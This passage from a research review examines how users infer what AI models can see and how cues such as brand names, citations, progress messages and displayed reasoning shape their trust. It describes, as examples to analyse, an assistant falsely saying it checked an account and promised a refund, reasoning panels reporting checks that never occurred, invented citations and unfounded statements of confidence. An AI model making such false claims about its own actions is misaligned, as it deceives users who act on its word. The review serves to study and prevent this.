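The companion video raised the average rating from 2.40 in the other groups to 2.76. Ratings of cognitive capacities, which included knowing and remembering things, rose from 4.47 to 5.00, and ratings of emotional ones from 1.62 to 2.15. Ratings of physical capacities, such as feeling tired, barely changed. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had also inferred capacities it hadn't mentioned. It appeared again in a second sample nine months later.

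Believing that an AI system "remembers things" is similar to believing that it has access to certain information, but not the same. One viewer might have been thinking of facts from the training data, and another of an earlier chat. Seeing more of a mind in the system also did not make people trust it more, so a customer could believe that an assistant named Maya remembers her and still doubt its arithmetic. Trust in the models' output was highest after the tool video, at 4.77, compared with 4.31 after the companion video.

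In the second study, which also looked at behaviour, 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by stating that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 77 percent of the time after the companion video, 74 after the tool video, 75 after the machine video and 76 after no video, differences small enough to be chance. The machine video made people somewhat warier of contradictory answers. They went along with 57 percent of those, compared with 62 percent across all groups.

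The five-minute video, a much stronger intervention than a name on a button, changed what people believed about language models but not how often they followed a model's advice. But the questions were trivia, with no penalty for a wrong answer, and they gave participants no reason to wonder what private information Theta could see.

### The company behind the model

Readers in the Hovland and Weiss experiment moved further towards an article's position when it carried a trusted name. If the same holds for chatbots, we would expect Americans to resist the arguments of a Chinese one. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested this with 403 US adults in April 2026. Participants read about a new model, either DiscoveryAI from an American company or ZhengheAI from a Chinese one. They then debated it for three rounds on whether some government surveillance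 is necessary or whether social media makes people stupid. Both companies were invented, and every participant debated OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against their opening view.

The debates raised participants' average agreement with the chatbot from 25.4 to 35.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. The nationality label made no detectable difference to this increase. Liu and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, and ruled out an effect larger than 0.28 standard deviations. They estimated that the results were about 12 times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one. That ratio fell to 3.5 for the surveillance topic, where suspicion of a Chinese model seems most natural, so the evidence that the label had no effect is weaker there.

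The label did affect one kind of trust. Before the conversation, participants' confidence in the Chinese model's benevolence and integrity was 0.26 standard deviations lower, but their confidence in its competence was the same. This matches the old distinction between trustworthiness and expertise.

Correlational evidence also suggests that the company's name matters little to users' trust. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science. Perceived expertise was among the strongest predictors of trust, but reputation was not a significant predictor. However, every student rated the same famous product, so the survey cannot show how changing the name would affect trust. In interviews covered in the next section, users of Microsoft's Copilot also showed no sign of basing their trust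 on their relationship with the company.

### Why persuasion is a poor measure of perceived access

None of this settles whether a brand leads people to overestimate what an assistant can see. In a debate about surveillance, the chatbot gives reasons that the participant can weigh without caring who built it. But a customer told "I've checked your account, and the $35 fee will be refunded" has no argument to weigh. The statement's value depends entirely on whether the assistant was in a position to know, and the customer has little besides the brand and the setting to judge that by.

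The measures also don't capture what people think an assistant can access. Liu and colleagues asked whether the model seemed competent, honest and caring. Two bank customers could give Ask Harbour the same scores on all three even if one thinks it can read her transactions, and so would wait for a refund that never comes, while the other thinks it can read only the help pages.

A brand is also likely to have more effect on what people think an assistant knows than on how clever they think it is. People assume that a bank's assistant can see their balance, because the bank has it, but not their dental records. Participants read that DiscoveryAI and ZhengheAI were new models from new companies. They had no reason to think that either company held data about them, so neither name was likely to suggest this kind of access.

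Researchers could measure the belief directly by giving people the same assistant under either a bank's name or an unknown one. Before typing anything, participants would mark whether they think the assistant can see the opening hours, the refund policy, their balance, and a record of a phone call they made last month. The researchers could then compare these answers with what the assistant can actually see, and note which details people type. None of the experiments described here did this.

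### A hospital's assistant with the hospital's real name

In health care, people often want chatbots to carry a trusted name or endorsement, though this cue might mislead them. Older Americans in the design workshops of *Leveraging Chatbots to Combat Health Misinformation for Older Adults* (2024) distrusted chatbots in general, but wanted one that came from a respected institution such as the Mayo Clinic and carried its name. People with asthma in *AI-Enhanced Conversational Agents for Personalized Asthma Support in People With Asthma* (2026) wanted an endorsement from their doctor or a charity rather than a business. Of 511 Saudi students in *AI chatbots for health information-seeking and self-diagnosis among Saudi university students* (2026), 65.1 percent favoured chatbots that an institution had verified.

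*Digital health information-seeking behaviors and trust in AI-based physician chatbots* (2026) surveyed Saudi patients with high blood pressure and found that those who were more involved with the health ministry's digital services were also more likely to trust a chatbot's guidance. The survey is correlational, and people who like official apps may also like chatbots. The paper recommends building chatbots into the ministry's Sehhaty app so that they benefit from the trust patients already have in the app.

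Suppose a hospital called St Brendan's puts its name on an assistant that uses a language model to answer questions from patient leaflets written by the hospital's clinicians. The name is accurate and the hospital vouches for the content, but the assistant isn't connected to patient records.

A woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner that St Brendan's prescribed, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. She does not mention the warfarin because she assumes the hospital's assistant already knows. The assistant relies on a general leaflet and replies that most adults can take ibuprofen with food for a few days. Although this is a reasonable answer to the question she typed, following it would be dangerous because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

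The St Brendan's name was accurate, and from it she rightly concluded that the hospital's clinicians had approved the information. She also wrongly concluded that the assistant could see her prescriptions. Unlike the Harbour customer, she was not misled by a false statement. The harm came from what she left out, so a reviewer who checked only the accuracy of the assistant's answers might never find it. Laws on professional titles, discussed later with consumer law, might not help either, since "St Brendan's" is not a professional title.

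The mistake was not simply hers, because the assistant gave her more reason to think it had seen her medical record than a leaflet would. Hospitals have put their names on leaflets and websites for years, and people don't assume that these draw on their records. A leaflet gives every reader the same text, and readers know they have to work out whether it applies to them. The assistant answered her question about her own knee, as a nurse on the hospital's phone line would, and that nurse would have either looked at her record or asked what else she was taking.

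Removing the name would be a poor solution, because patients would lose accurate information about who wrote the advice and might turn to a chatbot with no clinicians behind it. St Brendan's could keep the name and state beside it that the assistant cannot see records, though this would help only if patients read the notice. It could also have the assistant ask what other medicines a patient takes before answering any question about a drug. The patient would then mention the warfarin even if she believed the assistant could see her records.

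## Assistants built into products people already use

The patient at St Brendan's wrongly thought that the hospital's assistant could see her prescriptions. An assistant in her web browser might have been able to read them if she had the hospital's patient portal open in a tab. Companies have moved assistants from standalone websites into browsers, inboxes, social networks and operating systems, which contain far more for the software to read.

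On a separate chat site, users supply most of the personal information in the context by typing, pasting or uploading it, and they can scroll up to see what they have told the assistant. When the assistant is built into a browser, the software can add the current page, other tabs or the browsing history, so scrolling up no longer shows users everything the model received.

### Connectors, permissions and memory

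Embedded assistants get access to a user's information in three main ways. A connector links the assistant to another service, such as Gmail or a calendar. A permission lets it use information from the device or product, such as the user's location or open tabs. Memory carries information from earlier chats into later ones.

Product integrations also act as cues to what an assistant knows. Someone who has connected Gmail to an assistant has good reason to think it can read her email, but she knows only what it is allowed to read, not what it read for a particular answer. According to Google, Gemini works out for each prompt whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help. If it tells her that her table is booked for eight, the time may come from the restaurant's email or may be a plausible invention, and she can't tell which from the permission she granted.

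An assistant's current access to data can also come to differ from what users remember agreeing to. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, explains that switching off the "Keep activity" setting makes some connected apps unavailable, and switching it back on restores Gemini's access to them. If a user deletes an email, Gemini's answers may not reflect the change until days later. If a user switches off Personal Intelligence in one chat, Google turns it back on by default in the next.

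Some products do show which data went into an answer. PPC Land's *Google's AI now shows which of your apps it reads* describes small Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search icons that appear beside personalised answers and open the email or photo used. Woodward promised only that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" the personal information it used, and suggested that users ask it when it doesn't. Asking is a weaker check than opening the email, since the model writes the explanation and can get it wrong. Users can also press a button to regenerate an answer without personalisation and compare the two versions, although replies often vary a little anyway.

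### Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome

Microsoft and Google both build an assistant into their browsers. In May 2026, Microsoft retired Copilot Mode, a separate mode of its Edge browser, and moved most of its features into Edge itself (*New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile*, 2026). The comparison below is based on that announcement, Microsoft's *How Context Clues work in Copilot in Edge*, Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* and Google's privacy notice.

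| | Copilot in Edge | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| What it can read | Current page, open tabs, browsing history, past chats | Current tab, up to ten more tabs, addresses from the browsing history if the user asks for a page she visited, connected apps |
| What decides the sources | Edge chooses them for each prompt | Chrome shares the current tab by default, and the user adds or removes tabs |
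| What the screen shows | Visual cues when Copilot acts, listens or views the screen; a "Searching your history" message | A glowing underline on each tab in use; a list of shared tabs |
| What the chat record leaves out | The browsing data behind a reply | The page content behind a reply |
| How to stop it | One setting covers pages, tabs and history | Remove a tab, or turn off default sharing |

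Chrome underlines a tab when Gemini is using it, but the underline doesn't show how much Gemini has taken. Google warns that some of the page content Gemini uses "might not be visible to you". If the tab holds a Google Doc, Gemini may open the entire document from the user's account. According to Google's *Go Live with Gemini in Chrome*, sharing during a live voice conversation continues when the user moves to a different page in the same tab, so a person who shares a recipe and then opens a bank statement in that tab shares the bank statement too.

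Edge leaves more of the choice to the software, and Microsoft's help pages give different accounts of it. One gives "Help me plan a trip to Cannon Beach" as an example of a prompt for which Edge uses only the current page's address and title, the prompt itself and the earlier conversation. The page on Context Clues uses the same request to show Copilot analysing shared browsing data, which can include page content and browsing history. Both accounts can be true if Edge shares only the address and title in this case, but someone who has read both pages still can't tell whether last week's browsing will affect Copilot's answer.

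The two companies also get users' agreement differently. Google requires users to opt in to Gemini in Chrome. Microsoft repeatedly uses the phrase "with your permission" in its announcement, but according to its help page, Copilot shows first-time users either a permission request or only a notice, depending on their region. Some people may therefore have granted access by closing a notice.

### Twenty students using Copilot

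Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, studied how people understand such an assistant when they first use it. They recruited 20 students at King's College London who had used other assistants (16 had used ChatGPT) but not Copilot. In sessions of about an hour with an interviewer, each student used Copilot on a laptop running Edge to research the health effects of a cooking ingredient and to plan a weekend trip with transport, a museum and a restaurant. The students thought aloud as they worked, and the interviewer asked why they thought Copilot had chosen the information and websites it did.

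They most often pictured Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results. One said, "it's made its own search and then it's given me a concise list". This was roughly correct, because Copilot based its answers on results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The interface probably led them towards this belief by displaying messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" before the answer arrived.

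Their guesses about the data behind the answers were less consistent. Nearly everyone thought Copilot chose popular information, but they disagreed about what made it popular. One student, using Microsoft's browser, suggested the top five results on Google. Others suggested the sites with the most clicks, or the claims that appeared most often across its sources. Another thought Copilot learned from other users' ratings of its earlier answers. These guesses imply access to quite different data. An assistant can count repeated claims in public web pages, but it would need company records to use other users' ratings.

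When Copilot failed to find something, students often blamed the wording of their own prompt. Some wrote long, detailed prompts and others wrote short ones, and each group justified its habit with a theory of how Copilot worked. This suggests another reason experience may not correct false beliefs about what an assistant can access. A Harbour customer who gets a vague answer about her account may rephrase the question several times before she realizes the assistant can't see the account.

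The students showed no sign of trusting Copilot because of a relationship with Microsoft, although earlier research had found that people's trust in voice assistants rested partly on their past dealings with the company behind them. Microsoft supplied much of the software at the students' university, while most would have known OpenAI only through ChatGPT, yet nobody described the two companies differently. Many assumed from the brand that Copilot would favour Microsoft's own websites, which they regarded as normal business, but they apparently did not use the brand to judge how much Copilot knew.

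That finding is based on what people did not say. Seymour and colleagues did not vary the brand, and Microsoft would have no inside information about thyme or a trip to a museum. A student asking about tomorrow's meeting in Microsoft Teams might have relied much more on the company's name.

The sample was also small and unusual. Of the 20 students, 17 were women, the average age was 25, and all were using Copilot for the first time. Copilot ran on GPT-4, now an old model, and the researchers did not control which version of Copilot each student used. Edge has since added long-term memory and wider use of browsing history. A user who still thinks of Copilot as a search engine will roughly understand how it finds a restaurant, but may not suspect that it used her browsing history to choose one.

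### One function or three

In July 2026, Mao and colleagues tested whether making an assistant look more capable also makes it seem more intelligent, honest and caring. They had 270 Reddit users in the United States install a browser extension that the participants believed was a new AI assistant for Reddit. The extension displayed a prepared discussion about COVID-19 vaccines with an assistant's panel beside it. Some participants saw only a summary in the panel, while others also saw topic tags and a fact-check. About half of each group also saw a short rationale headed "Why this analysis". The researchers had written all the outputs in advance with AI tools, so participants shown the same features saw identical text.

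Participants then rated the assistant on six qualities: its range of functions, its intelligence, how much it seemed like a person, and its ability, integrity and benevolence. The extra functions raised the perceived range by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. They raised perceived intelligence by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. With 12 comparisons, one or two may look significant by luck, and the increase in perceived intelligence was no longer significant after a correction for this. The other four ratings did not reliably change either.

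The rationale had no reliable effect on any of the six. Three quarters of those who saw it remembered it, but its estimated effect on perceived intelligence was almost exactly zero. It may have raised perceived benevolence slightly, though that result was also not significant after the correction.

In the experiment, adding buttons mostly increased the number of buttons participants thought the assistant had. A survey without random assignment would have suggested a link to trust, because participants who thought the assistant had more functions also tended to think it more intelligent, and those who thought it more intelligent trusted it more on all three measures. A company looking only at these correlations might conclude that adding buttons would make people trust its assistant.

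This counts against a general halo, in which one impressive feature improves every opinion of a product, but small effects remain possible. Mao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, and the estimate for intelligence was positive. Participants also saw one fixed display and had little chance to try the assistant. The three functions took up more space than the single summary, so length may explain part of the result.

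In an exploratory analysis, the extra functions made the most difference to people who knew more about AI. These people may have read the panel more accurately, since it did show three functions. The experiment included no misleading cue. It also did not measure whether participants, who were all logged in, thought the assistant could see their Reddit votes, messages or browsing history. Participants could have counted the functions correctly and still been wrong about what the assistant could see.

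### One intelligence and several assistants

People may still generalise from one thing an assistant can do to another. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) measured this with trivia questions in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*. In January 2023, 203 US workers on the task site Mechanical Turk answered 16 sets of 12 questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. Two thirds then saw the true scores. The researchers chose AI models that scored about as well as the humans on each topic.

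Workers who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Workers who got feedback adjusted their estimates over the first few sets, but after all 16 sets they still rated the stronger AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate humans.

Workers also expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others. Kelly and colleagues called this expectation a "general intelligence" bias. They estimated how strongly each worker's view of the other player's skill in one topic correlated with their view of its skill in the rest. The correlations were much higher for AI than for people, although the real scores varied across topics in nearly the same way. After a first round with a weak AI, workers lowered their estimates of its skill in all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had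 already underestimated it. They learned some of its strengths and weaknesses, but not enough.

The experiment by Seymour and colleagues showed that people expect a single AI to be about equally good at different things. They describe this result as "a view of AI agents as a single, unified intelligence", but the experiment did not test whether people merge separate systems into one, because each worker judged only one other player. Applying the finding to what an AI can access, or to several assistants, is a reasonable guess.

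A user who sees an assistant read her email will presumably expect it to read her calendar too. Conversely, if it fails to find an email, she may decide that it can't read her calendar either, and leave an appointment on the screen that she would otherwise have closed.

With several assistants, users would also have to regard them as one system. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) offers some indirect evidence that they do, since it reports that people judge all AIs for the wrongdoing of one. But people could distrust all AIs equally without thinking that they share files. There is also evidence that labels can make people treat systems differently, since some of the shoppers in Koh and Sundar's wine experiments trusted a specialist agent more than a generalist one.

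The strongest reason to expect merging may be that companies give assistants in different products the same name. Google's privacy notice uses "Gemini" for the assistant in its phone app, Chrome, Android Auto, Google TV and Google Messages, among other places. With permission, Gemini in Chrome can use a person's precise location, but Gemini in Google Messages cannot. Someone who has asked Gemini in Chrome for the nearest coffee shop could reasonably expect the same help in Google Messages. Researchers could test the effect of a shared name by showing people what one assistant can read, then asking what they expect of a second assistant with the same name or a different one. None of the studies described here did so.

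### Too much access or too little

People sometimes discover that an assistant lacks access they assumed it had. *Beyond the Hype* (Joy, Ammari and Sheehan, 2025) describes a YouTube review of the Rabbit R1, a pocket device advertised as able to order a ride. When the reviewer asked for an Uber, the device replied that it could not process the request. That was annoying, but the reviewer knew no car was coming. The mistaken assumption does more damage when the assistant gives a convincing answer anyway, as Ask Harbour did.

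When an assistant reads something without the user noticing, the user usually sees no sign of it afterwards. Suppose a man has a letter from a cancer clinic open in one tab and several travel insurance quotes in others, and asks Copilot in Edge to compare his tabs. The software may send the letter to the model along with the quotes. If the answer mentions only prices, he has no reason to wonder what else Copilot read. In Chrome, he would have had to add the letter himself unless it was the current tab. Microsoft advises users not to share sensitive information that they would not want Copilot to use, and says they can remove it by closing tabs and clearing their history. This is sound advice, but only someone who already knows that Copilot reads tabs will think to follow it.

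Seymour and colleagues saw signs of both beliefs in the same interviews. Students complained that Copilot did not "know them" as TikTok did. They were probably right, since they were using a laptop supplied for the study. Yet they also quickly told Copilot a great deal about themselves, seemingly without much thought. One did not realise that a request for halal restaurants could reveal her religion until the interviewer raised privacy. None of the 20 participants asked Copilot what would happen to their data.

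People can also misread an answer when they don't know what information the assistant has access to. The students commonly believed that Copilot would give the same reply to the same question unless its sources changed. If those sources include a person's own browsing history, two friends can ask for the best winery in Napa and get different recommendations. Each may assume the recommendation reflects general opinion on the web, when it is partly based on their own browsing.

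No study described here measured how common either error is. Unnoticed access probably matters more in browsers and inboxes, where assistants can already read a great deal and users may have agreed to it months earlier. In banks and hospitals, where connecting an assistant to records takes more work, the larger problem will probably still be users assuming it has access it lacks. But the same people use both, and someone whose browser assistant reads every page she opens may be less likely to tell the hospital's assistant that she takes warfarin, because she assumes it already has her records.

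## Citations, progress messages and displayed reasoning

Many products now show signs of the work behind an answer, such as a numbered link after a sentence, a line of grey text that reads "Searching your files", or a panel listing the steps that led to the reply. Unlike a brand name, these cues are about one particular answer, and they give the user some reason to think that the assistant has just consulted something.

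Suppose Harbour adds citations, progress messages and displayed reasoning to its app but still has not given the assistant a tool for looking up accounts. The customer asks about her $35 fee and sees "Reviewing your account" for two seconds. The reply promises a refund and links to the bank's public page on overdraft fees. A panel below it reads, "Checked recent charges and confirmed eligibility." The link, the message and the panel all look equally official. The link leads to a real page that the assistant retrieved, but the message and the panel describe a check that never happened.

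### How software attaches a citation

In one common design, the software retrieves passages before the model answers, numbers them, and instructs the model to add the matching number after any sentence that relies on one. The model generates these numbers the same way it generates words, and the software turns them into links. Each linked page therefore exists, and the model had its text available. The citation can still be wrong, because the model may put a 3 after a sentence that passage 3 does not support.

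Other systems write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built an experimental chatbot that worked this way for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Their software sent each finished ChatGPT answer to Google's search engine and attached the top results. These pages may well support the answer, but the model generated it without them.

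A model can also write a reference without searching, complete with author, title and web address. Some of these references are accurate because the work appears often in the training data. Others combine the name of a real journal with a plausible title for a paper that doesn't exist.

A user can open a link to check whether the page exists and supports the sentence, but she can't tell whether the model had the page when it answered. This matters little to someone who wants the population of Lima, but it matters to the Harbour customer because the page on overdraft fees confirms the refund rules and doesn't show that anyone looked at her account.

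### What a progress message reports

When a model calls a tool, the software can display a label that a designer wrote in advance, such as "Searching your files". The label is good evidence only that a search began. The search may cover one folder out of ten, find nothing, or find a file that has no effect on the answer, and the user may see the same label in each case.

Similar words can appear when no search has taken place. A designer can put messages on a timer to give people something to read while they wait, so the text changes every second or two whatever the software is doing. The model can also write "Let me look through your files" as part of its reply, just as Ask Harbour wrote "I've checked your account". Products often show real status lines in smaller or paler type outside the reply, but this helps only users who know that the software produces that text and the model produces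 the rest. Even those users could mistake a message on a timer for a real status line, because both would appear in the same type.

People can learn something true from progress messages tied to real tool calls, as the London students probably did from Copilot's search messages. A message that named the files the software had opened would be even more useful. None of the experiments described below tested progress messages, so any claim about how they affect belief is inferred from research on other cues.

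### What displayed reasoning contains

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they reply. This text becomes part of the context, so it influences the reply, and it often makes answers to hard problems more accurate. Products commonly hide the full text and show a summary, also written by a model.

The panel reflects a real operation if the model did produce working and the summary follows it. Even then, the panel is a summary of text a model generated, not a log of what the software did. If the working includes "I checked the fee schedule", only a record of a tool call can confirm the check. The working may also omit something that affected the answer, because the way a model generates text doesn't ensure that the written steps match the calculations that produce the reply.

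A product can also ask the model to justify an answer it has already given, then show an explanation that played no part in reaching that answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had the model answer multiple-choice questions, then prompted it again to explain the option it chose. A reader who saw only the explanation could easily have mistaken it for the reasoning that led to the choice.

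### Relevant, random and broken citations

In Ding and colleagues' March 2024 experiment, 303 people each asked the chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the addresses came from other participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer.

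Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was small enough to be chance.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their direct evidence for this is weak. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only about 0.13, an increase that could easily be due to chance. They also treat some 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten, so all of these differences are less certain than they appear.

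A better argument for the same conclusion is that participants checked the address for only about one cited answer in ten. For the rest, relevant and random citations looked identical, so a bare "[1]" must have had the same effect on trust either way. The lower average trust with random citations probably came more from chance differences between the groups than from participants noticing that the citations were irrelevant.

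People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues interpret this correlation as a sign that sceptical people check more, rather than as an effect of checking. Answers whose random citations had been checked received an average trust rating of 7.55, about the same as answers with no citations. Yet participants who had uncovered an irrelevant web address did not trust the chatbot's next answers any less.

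Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested several cues on a much larger scale, with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Participants read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines for adults. The wording was the same in every group, and only the presentation differed. Participants rated each answer from one to seven on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the study measured trust as the average of these ratings.

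| Group | People | What they saw | Trust compared with the plain AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answer | 814 | The answer, labelled as AI-generated, without links | – |
| Reference links | 785 | The same answer with clickable links | +0.091 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 817 | The same answer with some statements coloured | −0.157 |
| Social feedback | 857 | The same answer with the share of users who found it helpful | +0.018 |
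| Explanation | 812 | The same answer, after an introduction to how AI search works | −0.011 |
| Traditional search | 842 | The same text, presented as an ordinary search result | +0.043 |

Li and Aral also ran a stricter test, which reshuffled people between groups to see how often gaps of this size would arise by luck. Only the effects of links and highlighting passed, and links passed narrowly, with a 3 percent chance of a gap that large arising by luck. The increase of 0.091 on a seven-point scale is small, though it was larger among people without a college degree and those who had not worked in technology.

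In the links group, some answers contained one faulty link among the good ones. The faulty link was broken for five of the questions and led to an irrelevant page for two. These answers scored 0.021 points lower than answers with sound links. That difference could be chance, and the data make a drop of more than about 0.05 unlikely. Because each of these answers had only one bad link, the result doesn't establish that people would overlook a page on which every link failed.

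Li and Aral left two questions out of this comparison because Google's own answers already contained errors. The answer about government policy to fight inflation included measures for fighting deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links clearly raised trust on only three topics, and inflation was one of them. People trusted this wrong answer more because it had links, even though one of them led to an article that would have exposed the mistake.

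### Showing doubt

The highlighting in Li and Aral's experiment copied a feature Google had offered in its chatbot. Green meant a search had found content similar to the statement, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Li and Aral checked the claims and added the colours by hand. Some answers had both colours, and others had only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower in answers with only orange than in those with both, so the orange-only answers may account for most of the overall drop.

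People have good reason to trust an answer less once they learn that other sources contradict parts of it, though Li and Aral present this loss of trust as a cost of making uncertainty explicit. The experiment measured how much people trusted the answers, not whether they trusted the right ones. Whether people trust the right answers is also the main question about the purpose-built accuracy indicators and warning labels discussed later with disclosure rules.

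Steyvers and colleagues did measure this. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and the probability of the option it picks is a rough measure of its confidence. Users don't normally see that number. The researchers gave 301 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The questions came from academic and professional exams or from trivia quizzes. Newer models have since replaced the three used in the study, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

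The researchers compared people's confidence with the model's in two ways. One was calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If people give each answer in a batch a 90 percent chance of being right and 60 percent are right, the error for that batch is 30 points. The overall error is the average across all batches. With ordinary explanations, people's error was much larger than the model's for all three models. On the exam questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the model was right.

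Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models' own probabilities scored between 75 and 78 percent, while the people who read the explanations scored 59 or 60. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the reader.

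The overestimates would probably be smaller in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50 to 63 percent correctly. People used to a chatbot that answers most simple questions correctly would expect more. That does not explain why participants were so poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers instructed the models to say in their explanations that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of how likely the answer was to be right. People's confidence closely followed the wording. Someone who reads "I am sure" in a chatbot's reply can't tell from the phrase whether the developer has tied it to a measured probability.

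Length had a similar effect. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. Across the three models, they scored 54 percent on discrimination with long explanations and 57 percent with the briefest replies, and the analysis favoured no real difference. A panel of displayed reasoning also adds a lot of text, so it may raise confidence in the same way, but these experiments didn't include one.

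To see what honest wording would do, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their data using only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. People's calibration and discrimination both improved, but their final answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, because they seldom knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. They chose the same answer as the model in 82 percent of cases. A bank customer or a patient can make better use of a warning because she can call someone who has the record.

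### Why a fast answer seems confident

People also judge others' confidence by their behaviour. A colleague who answers at once usually seems surer than one who hesitates, and speed is a fairly good guide to confidence in people. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) examined whether observers apply the same rule to machines, using seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each.

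In the first, participants watched an agent decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the agent seemed from 0 to 100. Half of the choices supposedly came from another person and half from a robot, but the same statistical model, based on the records of earlier human participants, generated the accuracy and response times of both. Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 on average and the person's at 45.7.

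Faster choices made both agents seem more confident, and the effect of speed was about a quarter stronger for the robot. But speed does not explain why the robot seemed more confident overall, since both agents were equally fast. The gap also remained in two more experiments where both responded in about a quarter of a second. In one of these, participants read only the words "computer algorithm" and saw no picture of a robot.

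Colombatto and Fleming attribute the gap to what people already believe about a machine's accuracy. The gap shrank to four points when the agents judged which of two countries had more people. It disappeared overall when they named the emotion on a face, a task people may not expect machines to do well. In the last experiment, participants first watched one algorithm that was right 79 percent of the time and another that was right 54 percent. The two then performed equally well, but participants still rated the formerly better one as more confident, at 58.9 against 55.1. Because the researchers created the difference in expectations themselves, this is good evidence that expectations help cause the effect.

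The effect can also change people's decisions. In another experiment, participants made a choice and could revise it after receiving advice. They were more willing to change their minds on an algorithm's advice than on a person's, although the two advisers were equally accurate.

None of these agents wrote sentences, and choosing between two striped patterns is very different from discussing a bank fee. Still, the finding about speed suggests one way chatbots could mislead. A chatbot's response time depends on the length of the reply, how busy the servers are and which tools the software runs. A reply that invents a refund may arrive sooner than one that reports a real refund, because no account lookup slows it down, and the speed could make it more convincing.

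A long silence might look like hesitation, but a progress message such as "Reviewing your account" makes the same wait look like work. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who received citations trusted the answers more, but they also waited slightly longer while the software searched, so the separate effects of the citations and the wait are unknown.

### Whether people use citations to verify

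A company can reply that these cues let users check an answer. This is a good defence of citations. A reader who doubts a claim can follow the link and test it in a minute instead of starting the search again. She only needs to open the links behind the claims that matter to her. Other readers benefit too if the few who check report the errors they find.

Google users rarely click the links in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults who agreed to share them. The records covered nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes Pew's finding that people clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary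 search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one.

Part of the drop from 15 to 8 percent reflects the kinds of searches that get summaries. Li and Aral also ran 11,372 real search queries in seven countries, and Google returned an AI answer for 49 percent of the questions but only 4 percent of the searches for a particular website. Someone who types a shop's name to reach its site will almost certainly click, so these searches raise the click rate for results without summaries. The 1 percent figure does not depend on that comparison, but it should also be interpreted carefully, because a person who wants the boiling point of water has no reason to open a source.

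People seem to check citations more often when they are rating their trust in each answer. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42 percent of those who saw citations looked at the address behind at least one of them over ten questions. This was 25 percent among people shown one citation per answer and 58 percent among those shown five. But looking required only moving the mouse and showed only the address, which is weak evidence that the page supports the sentence, even if the address looks relevant.

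The defence also assumes that people who look will notice a fault. Participants in Li and Aral's links group spent about six seconds longer on each question than those who saw the plain AI answer. They spent the most time on their first question, yet a faulty link in that answer had no detectable effect on how much they trusted it or the answers that followed.

The evidence so far suggests that citations somewhat raise trust among everyone who sees them, but that only a minority use them to check anything. Citations are still worth keeping, since that minority would lose a useful tool without them. But deployers can't leave the checking to users, because most readers will never find out whether a linked page supports the sentence it is attached to.

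The defence is much weaker for progress messages and displayed reasoning, because they usually give the user nothing to open. A customer who reads "Reviewing your account" can't inspect the review. Google's small icons beside personalised answers in Gemini work better because they open the email or photo itself. Harbour could similarly link a promised refund to its entry in the customer's list of transactions, where she could see the $35. The bank could not provide a working link until it had connected the assistant to her account.

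## What assistants say about their own access

A user who doubts a progress message can ask the assistant whether it opened her account or whether anyone will read her complaint. Asking a bank clerk usually works, because he knows whether he has just opened a file. But an assistant generates this answer the same way it generates its other replies, so the answer may be no more reliable than the progress message.

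### Why a model claims access it lacks

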